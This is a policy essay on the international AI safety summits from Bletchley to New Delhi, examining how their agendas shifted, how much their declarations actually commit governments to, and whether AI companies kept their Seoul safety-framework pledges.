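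These critics work on AI risk or follow it closely, and they were bitterly disappointed, so their accounts may be somewhat exaggerated. For example, Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the opening address similarly. *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes a milder remark, in which Bouverot called for a move "from science fiction to the real world" of using AI. The quoted remark does not mention extinction or loss of control, and the press kit had used nearly the same phrase about making AI less mysterious to the public.

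Still, the critics had reason to think their concerns were being dismissed. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as Campos and Touzet noted. Bouverot had also said before the summit that there was no evidence yet that an AI system could escape human control. She seems to have sincerely believed this, and someone who does has no reason to give the subject a main session. But the banner was an odd choice for a summit that had a scientific report on that subject in a side room.

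The speech by the American vice-president, JD Vance, leaves less room for interpretation. He said that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he called the title of an earlier conference. *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), a radio report, includes the recording, and The Spectator's transcript of the speech matches it. Vance added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". France did not write the speech, but it hosted the summit and had already made the same point more politely by changing the summit's name.

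The programme included some discussion of AI's harms alongside the promotion. Bouverot said in her opening speech that AI's use of energy and resources was on an unsustainable path (Milmo, 2025, *‘Engine of inequality’*, The Guardian), and speakers also raised inequality in the first exchanges. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of present harms "notably muted", but it did take place in the main hall. The hosts were willing to discuss environmental damage there, perhaps because France could offer its nuclear power stations as part of the answer.

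### Did the host cause the change?

Some observers blamed wider events more than French ambition. Vincent Ginis, writing in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, thought competition between states had displaced the discussion of risk. Once governments treat AI companies as national assets, they have less reason to cooperate, and disagreement among scientists lets each government choose the expert opinion that suits it. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, attributed the change to France's ambition, the movement for openly available AI models, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched leading models at a fraction of the cost.

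In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority to make room for its own vision of AI governance. That was four months before Donald Trump won the American election and about half a year before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so France had made its choice for its own reasons. Later events made the choice look shrewd.

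The wider shift beyond the host country also mattered. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that the host's interests don't explain. A French government determined to discuss loss of control would probably have struggled to interest Vance, but it could still have given the scientists an afternoon in the main hall.

### New Delhi, February 2026

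India held a much larger summit. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a guide from the government's Press Information Bureau, divided the subject among seven working groups, called chakras: skills and jobs, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, efficient and sustainable systems, access to computing power and data, and economic development. More than 100 countries had taken part in these groups before the summit opened.

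Only the "Safe and Trusted AI" group, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, had safety as its main subject. Its one-line description promised "transparency, accountability, and shared safeguards for innovation". None of the seven groups' descriptions mentioned misuse or loss of control. Singh insisted to Transformer that the safety of frontier models was still on the agenda, and the group was preparing a shared collection of AI testing tools and a framework for global governance, though there was little detail about the framework. But Singh also said that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" because in the two years since, "the worst has not come true".

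Two quiet years were a weak reason to move on, because most of the dangers discussed at Bletchley concerned models that did not exist yet. Only the week before, as Transformer pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

It is hard to say exactly how much of the programme dealt with frontier risks. On the eve of the opening, Gupta examined 793 public events. Government bodies had helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. In what he called a rough keyword analysis, he found that words such as "growth", "productivity" and "scale" were very common, while "accountability", "surveillance" and "discrimination" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions. He was looking for human rights language and did not publish a count of sessions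 on misuse or loss of control.

Even so, his results show that present harms fared badly too. In New Delhi, hypothetical catastrophes received less time, as the critics of Bletchley had wanted, but most of the freed time went to business rather than to the people AI was already hurting. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, reported that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, made this complaint on the only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

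Participants still discussed safety. On 20 February, for example, two members of a computing association's policy council led an hour-long discussion on going beyond purely technical approaches to AI safety. The speakers argued that AI systems fail partly because of the institutions around them, according to Digital Watch's summary, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, told Nolan that delegates had also discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". He said the official outcome did not reflect those conversations.

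The summit's exhibition had more than 850 exhibitors in ten themed pavilions, and some policymakers told Nolan that the whole summit often felt like a trade fair. The organisers also collected more than 250,000 pledges for an "AI responsibility campaign" in 24 hours, which earned them a Guinness World Record.

The exhibition explains most of the attendance at the New Delhi summit. India's government put in-person attendance at about 600,000 in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), compared with about 100 at Bletchley. But the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that more than 500,000 people visited the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). The total includes exhibition visitors as well as ministers, so the foreign ministry's count of 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations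 is a better basis for comparison with Bletchley.

The investment figures need even more care. Vaishnaw said on 20 February that pledges had passed $250 billion for infrastructure, with about $20 billion more for young technology companies. His ministry later put the total at more than $200 billion, and Nolan reported that Vaishnaw expected it within two years. Two Indian conglomerates could account for that whole sum, since Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spend at an even pace, they will invest only a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

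Some of the money was not new either. The ministry's summary included a $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam, but the government's guide had listed a Google hub there eight days before the summit opened. A host has an incentive to count old plans with new ones because the total looks more impressive.

The guests also had products to promote. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, used his address to reject centralised oversight of AI and to recommend that other countries build on American technology. The host and its most powerful guest both wanted to talk about adoption, and neither had much to gain from challenging the other.

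### The case for talking about benefits

Most of the countries at the New Delhi summit have no company that builds frontier models, so they cannot redesign those models to be safer. But they can influence who gets to use AI, in which languages and at what price. Transformer, which was scathing about the Paris summit, accepted that developing countries understandably worry more about access to the technology than about catastrophes.

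The benefits they have in mind are concrete. The Indian government's guide describes a voice chatbot that works in 11 regional languages and has answered more than 9.5 million queries from farmers about a state income scheme. Another public scheme rents out computing power for AI at less than half the usual world price. A government with hundreds of millions of informal workers can understand the risks of AI and still find such projects more urgent than testing whether software can copy itself.

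Unreliable access to AI can also be a risk. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs control over "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to American models. But Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report and has no such product, similarly warned that countries needed a "Plan B" if they could not trust their supplier.

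A wider agenda can also bring new people into the discussion of safety. Rachel Adams, who founded a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream conversations about AI safety had included too little expertise from the Global South. She and her partners used the summit to launch a research network on AI safety for those countries. Some commentators preferred the new direction. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

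Wood also wanted summits to discuss AI's benefits, and blindness to the upside was the fourth of his seven failure modes. Avoiding that failure takes more than the cheerful speeches given in Paris and New Delhi, because he had in mind goals as large as ending chronic disease. Most of the money in New Delhi was for data centres. Google announced a fund for AI in science, but it was worth $30 million, compared with Reliance's $110 billion. Data centres may well contribute to great discoveries, but companies would build them without a summit.

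### How to tell a wider agenda from a lost subject

A summit can add sessions on farming and medicine alongside those on loss of control or in place of them. Both changes make the summit more optimistic, so its mood is poor evidence of which one happened.

A summit's title is also a poor guide to what happened there. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* observed that every summit since Bletchley had left "Safety" out of its name. That includes Seoul, where ministers discussed self-copying systems and companies made their most detailed safety promises so far.

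The official agendas give a rough first measure.

| Summit | Participants | Place of safety in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 | Three of eight first-day roundtables on frontier dangers; second-day meeting on testing new models |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | One of five themes, "Trust in AI" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 600,000, including exhibition visitors | One of seven working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI" |

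Safety's share of sessions fell each time, but the number of safety sessions may still have risen because the total grew so much. If only 2% of the 793 events in New Delhi had dealt with frontier risks, that would still have been about 16 sessions, twice the number of first-day roundtables at Bletchley. A useful count would give the number of sessions as well as the share, and would exclude sessions that use the word "trust" but discuss something else. Session descriptions can help when they name a specific problem, such as models that deceive their testers, but a phrase like "shared safeguards for innovation" could describe almost anything.

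Even a careful count would give the panel in the distant room on the last afternoon in New Delhi the same weight as a session with Modi in the front row. How ministers spend their time is better evidence. An exhibition does no harm if ministers at a later summit first spend as long on testing the next models as those at Bletchley did. But if they give testing ten minutes because they are due at an investment announcement, promotion has taken time away from it.

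France's handling of unfinished work from the Seoul summit is even more revealing, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the right balance between promotion and risk. The Seoul ministers' proposals on risk thresholds and the companies' safety frameworks were both due by the Paris summit, which was the obvious place to examine them. If France had only wanted to add innovation and culture, it could have kept a session for this work. It left the companies' follow-up out of the programme and put the scientific report in a side event, which is good evidence that promotion displaced risk in Paris.

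New Delhi is a less clear case. India improved on Paris by giving safety a working group and some sessions, but the organisers covered so many subjects that severe risks could easily get lost. There were seven working groups, and Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a group that holds international discussions on AI safety, thought the organisers should have pushed "one thing, maybe two" instead. The ministers' diaries for that week would show whether frontier risks were ever among their top priorities.

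## When is a summit declaration more than good intentions?

The work on risk thresholds that was not part of the Paris programme began as one sentence in the statement ministers signed in Seoul. Unusually, the ministers said in it what they planned to produce and roughly when. Most of what governments sign at summits is closer to Wood's example, "We believe AI must be fair".

A declaration that AI must be fair doesn't require its signatories to change anything. No government argues for unfair AI, so signing doesn't distinguish a careful government from a careless one. The word "fair" is also vague. A bank might call its lending software fair because it applies one rule to everybody, while a campaigner calls it unfair because it turns down so many people from poor districts, and both could sign the declaration. One priority in the Paris text issued by the French presidency was "Ensuring AI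 is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories did not say how anyone would measure these seven qualities.

A summit declaration also needs little formal approval. Officials negotiated the Paris text for weeks, but EU governments approved it in about a day. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and finished the next evening, with every delegation in favour. A treaty usually has to pass through national parliaments, where opponents can ask what it will cost.

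### When free words carry information

Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of it. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and chooses a message. The receiver, knowing that the sender may have reasons to mislead, then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

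In an invented example, government A knows how strictly it will restrain its own AI companies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Government B considers every value equally likely. B wants to match A exactly, but A wants B to go 10 points further because A's companies would gain from that. If B believed any number A announced, A would always exaggerate, so B does not believe exact numbers.

Two rough messages can still convey information. A says "lightly" if its true value is below 30 and "strictly" if it is above. B then chooses the middle of the range A indicated, 15 or 65. If A's true value is exactly 30, it would like B to choose 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so A gains nothing by using the wrong word.

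If their interests were only 2 points apart, A could use as many as five different messages. At 25 points or more, B could learn nothing from A's messages. A would say "strictly" no matter what it intended, and B would ignore it.

We should therefore expect some vagueness in a declaration from governments whose interests partly conflict. The model also suggests that promises can work without enforcement when governments' interests align. Governments that test AI models all gain if their methods give comparable results, so each has a reason to describe its own methods truthfully. But in a race to build the best model, each government would like its rivals to slow down more than it does, so the others have little reason to believe an unenforced promise of restraint.

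A real summit is more complicated than this, with dozens of signatories to one text and reputations at stake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. It traces that approach to work from 1981. Governments can also move closer to those conditions by letting an outsider check their promises.

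### Promises that are easy to keep

Lawyers call texts like the summit declarations soft law. Hard law is precise and binding, and it gives a court or another outside body the power to interpret it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects, which has advantages. Governments can agree on it sooner, keep more control over their own affairs, and compromise more easily with other countries. They can also revise it as they learn more, which matters for AI because a treaty with exact technical limits could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. Governments can also start cooperating under soft law and adopt stricter rules later.

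Governments often leave monitoring out of their agreements. The legal scholar Guzman finds this puzzling, since international law offers few ways to enforce a promise and states need every means of making their promises credible. One explanation is that a penalty hurts the country that breaks the agreement without helping the others much, so governments that might break it themselves prefer weak penalties. Soft law can also get in the way of hard law, a possibility that *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) considers alongside more hopeful ones. For example, a minister who opposes an AI law can point to a voluntary declaration and say that governments are already dealing with the problem.

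Even a perfect record of keeping promises can mislead. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member hears that one district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds no more mistakes at its concerts than at those in a district without cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose which agreements to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

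Downs and colleagues defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries each charge 100% tariffs, and the more they agree to cut, the more each can gain by cheating. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

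They also found shallow agreements in practice. Under the SALT II arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could increase their total nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, by contrast, governments adopted more demanding rules and strengthened the penalties at the same time.

Downs and colleagues were arguing against scholars who thought that states break agreements mostly because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed, and who therefore preferred help and openness to punishment. The nuclear and conventional arms cuts around the end of the Cold War gave these scholars some support, since the cuts were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the collapse of the Soviet system made those cuts look deeper than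 they were. Both approaches depend on somebody finding out whether a government kept its word, so the dispute matters less for summit texts than it might seem.

### Testing the clauses

A checkable commitment is a promise that states who will do what, by when, and who will verify it. A labour ministry could turn "AI must be fair" into one if it promised to publish, by a set date, how often its benefits software wrongly refused claims from men and from women, and asked the national audit office to check the figures. People could then tell whether the ministry had kept its promise, even if they still disagreed about whether the software was fair.

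To give the governments the benefit of the doubt, we can apply these four parts to the strongest clause in each summit text, leaving aside promises to hold another meeting.

In the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the countries said they would focus on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". Each country would make its own policy, but the commitment is vague about what counts as one. A law would count, and so might a short guidance note, because the signatories added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They set no date and named no one to check that they followed through. They also used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, most damagingly where they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

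The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) was more specific about institutions. In it, the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies. The actors and the action are reasonably clear, since an outsider can tell whether an institute exists. But a promise to support work already under way is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and the declaration again set no date and named no verifier.

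The ministers who met the next day went furthest. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set out their plan to "identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the dangerous capabilities. It specified the actors (27 governments and the EU, with none in charge), the product (a set of proposals) and the deadline (the start of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025), but not who would verify the work.

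Press and government accounts made this promise sound firmer than it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, whose headline mentioned "red lines", reported that the countries had committed to developing shared risk thresholds. The UK Government's web page introducing the text, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), called the results "concrete steps". The ministers had stated only an "ambition" to have proposals ready "for consideration", which would leave every government free to reject them.

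The clearest clause in the Paris declaration was about a platform to support shared data, models and technical help, not about severe risks. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, had "launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". No other summit text identifies the responsible governments so exactly. But the founders did not say what the platform would deliver, when, or who would check. On safety, the Paris signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue their work on transparency, which a government could do without changing anything.

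The New Delhi text is the weakest of the five. In the version published by India's foreign ministry, the participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) wrote, "We recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools that the summit's safety group had prepared. The collection may be useful, but no signatory promised to build, fund or use it. The participants also "take note" of other initiatives six times, and the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

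| Text | Strongest clause | Actor | Action | Date | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | National policies on frontier risks | Yes | Vague | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Support for AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes, but already under way | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Proposals for risk thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Public-interest AI platform | Yes, nine countries | Launched, but results unspecified | No | No |
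| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Shared testing tools | No | No | No | No |

Another reader might judge the actions more generously. The last column is less open to dispute, because none of these clauses makes anyone responsible for checking.

### Which dangers did governments name?

A declaration without a checkable commitment can still be useful if governments use it to admit that a danger exists.

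| Text | Loss of control | Severe misuse | Future capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, as "issues of control" | Yes, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Yes, in general terms |
| Seoul Declaration | No | No | Only as challenges AI "may present" |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Yes, with specific behaviours | Yes, chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| Paris Statement | No | No | No |
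| New Delhi Declaration | No | No | No |

Leaders and ministers at the Seoul summit issued separate texts a day apart, but the leaders named none of the severe dangers that the ministers described. The ministers explicitly included systems that companies might design in the future.

In Paris, governments discussed market concentration, jobs, energy use and the reliability of information. These are real problems, but none requires an AI system more advanced than those of 2025. The New Delhi declaration does not even use the words "risk" or "safety". The summit had a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding section of the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the signatories say only that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better.

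The missing words were already absent from the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February that is almost identical to the final text. Nolan reported that many expected the declaration on the Friday of the summit and that it came out late on Saturday, but the delay brought only small corrections to the language.

### Vague words that rivals will sign

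Rivals may sign a declaration only if its wording is vague. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* called the number and importance of the countries "very good" and hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

By the logic of cheap talk, the Bletchley declaration's warning that AI might cause a catastrophe was more informative than a statement that AI must be fair, because it was slightly awkward to make. A government that wants to sell its companies' AI abroad gains little by admitting that such products might be so dangerous. The warning was also useful to diplomats, because an American official who raised the subject in Beijing could point to words that China had already accepted, and a Chinese official could do the same in Washington.

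The defence is weaker for the later texts. The Seoul ministers were much more specific, and the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and 24 other countries still signed, though China did not. China, the United States, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it did not contain the word "risk". Rivalry between Washington and Beijing can't fully explain the omission, since both had accepted much stronger wording in 2023. By 2026 the US government openly disliked talk of AI safety, and India had chosen to hold a summit about impact. The drafters also had to satisfy about 90 countries, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley.

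Getting more countries to sign a declaration can justify some vagueness, provided it still includes something that one of them might have preferred to leave out. The Bletchley countries included such a statement, but it is hard to find one in the New Delhi text.

### What happened after the signatures

Governments began using the Bletchley Declaration almost immediately. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group agreed on testing new models and said it was "building on" the declaration, according to the UK government's record. The countries met again in 2024, as they had said they would. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, nearly a year after the summit, so at least one government still thought the text worth endorsing.

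The Seoul leaders' most productive promise was in an annex to their declaration. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for safety research. They set no deadline and did not name the partners. Yet the safety institutes met in San Francisco later that year, and South Korea pledged to found an institute, according to the Korea Economic Institute. This is the summit series' best example of soft law starting cooperation. The participants' interests were also close, since each institute could learn from the others' tests while giving up little. Some of these governments might have worked together anyway, so it is uncertain how much the promise changed what they did.

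The Paris Statement contains no risk thresholds and does not mention the ministers' plan for them. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", including those made by companies. Officials may have drafted threshold proposals in private, but nobody had the task of reporting whether they had, because the ministers had not named a verifier.

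Governments would have given up more by agreeing to thresholds than they did by setting up a research network. A country with a leading AI company might have had to stop that company while a rival continued. The network went ahead and the thresholds did not appear in the Paris text, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. But two outcomes are weak evidence, and the change of host and the American election could also explain them.

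We can see this failure only because the ministers set a date. A missed promise may be a sign of ambition. Downs and colleagues noted that the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was both the most ambitious arms control agreement that governments had made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95% heavier than announced. The New Delhi Declaration contains no commitment specific enough for anyone to show that a country has broken it.

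The later texts also gave governments fewer occasions to account for earlier promises. The Paris signatories listed four events where they could follow up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and the AI for Good summit, but not the next meeting in their own series, in New Delhi. The Seoul text referred to Bletchley, and the Paris text referred to both, but the New Delhi text does not mention any earlier summit. At the end of it, the signatories look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", without saying which ones.

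## Can governments rely on the promises companies make at summits?

Companies promised more in Seoul than governments did. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four others, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined later. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government endorsed neither of the Seoul texts.

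AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full wording. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set risk thresholds, explain how the company had chosen them, give examples of situations it would find intolerable, and say what it planned to do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A note at the end adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

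This is close to a checkable commitment, because an outsider knows who made it, what they promised to do and by when. But nobody had the job of verifying it. The companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking their conduct. They also kept the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they published their reasons.

The promise was easy for some signatories to keep. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that the promise's drafters took inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so those three had agreed to continue something they were already doing. It was much harder for companies like Naver and G42, which had to write a framework from scratch in under nine months.

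Governments already had some reason to be cautious about company promises before the Seoul summit. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to give Britain's new institute access to unreleased models, but three had not yet done so by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

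### Who published a framework

The promise was due on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published grades for the original sixteen companies. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the same tracker and reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

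METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all twenty signatories and what each has published.

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
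| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those twelve belong to the original sixteen, the same number that the tracker had listed as fully or partially compliant in February. Companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as defaulters, which makes eight defaulters, including all three Chinese companies, among the twenty signatories.

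The companies that published no framework have a partial excuse. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and some of these companies may have felt they had none. But they knew that when they signed, and they could have said so in a framework.

### Could anyone tell when a company had crossed its own line?

Even a framework published on time might contain little of substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework ignored it to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and firm wording ("we will") earned more than loose wording ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored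 lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores look worse than they are, because the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have had only a few years. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most of them could have done far better with methods already in use at other AI companies.

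The thresholds were a particular weakness. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Meta described the dangers more concretely. One of its scenarios is an AI system that carries out an entire attack, without human help, on a company network with up-to-date security. Testers could build such a network and see whether a model breaks in.

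Companies have a technical reason for avoiding numbers. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that abilities are currently easier to measure than risks. A laboratory can find out whether a model can write a working cyber attack, but the chance that someone will use it to cut off a city's electricity depends on criminals, power companies and luck. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by ability for this reason, but a company that does so still has to say which result on which test counts as crossing the threshold.

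The companies did even worse at planning for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave none of them more than 10% for looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. The frameworks cover familiar categories, mostly cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2023, Wood worried most about abilities that nobody had planned, and a company that tests only for the items on its list is likely to find those late. Plans for containing a loss of control were also thin, and often only described future research.

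The study has limits. The researchers belong to SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write the framework that ranked third, and they based their criteria on a model of good practice that some of them had proposed earlier. They also judged companies' documents, not their behaviour. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, while the researchers gave it 21%.

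A framework can also be a poor guide to what a company does. xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds, then in July 2025 released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. It released the model without the report on test results that it had promised. The final framework came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, without the thresholds. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but a promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it once its model exceeds the limits.

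*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and recommends that they hire outsiders to check. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

### Two wider tests of company promises

The Seoul commitments may not be typical, so an older set is a useful comparison. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing, labelling AI-generated images and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met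 each indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have guarded its models. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they catch spies among their staff, and most of the eight commitments included no promise to publish anything. Some signatories, such as Salesforce, also did not mainly build large models. The companies may therefore have behaved better than the 53% figure suggests. Governments cannot rely on that possibility, though, because the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues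 could not establish whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

In the most recent test, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies on their conduct as well as their promises. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Seventeen months after the Paris summit, Mistral and Z.ai still had no full safety framework.

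The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Those promises were the core of what companies had offered in Seoul. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, hardly sounds neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The index's letter grades also average seven people's opinions. But the finding about the promises does not depend on anyone's grading, and readers can check it by comparing old documents with new ones.

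### A promise that changed

Anthropic's change is the best documented of the four. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any competitor had a framework. Under the policy, if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further, and it would pause if it could not.

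On 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards moved to the second list. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has yet to do the same.

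Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic argues that pausing while such rivals continued would do little good, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

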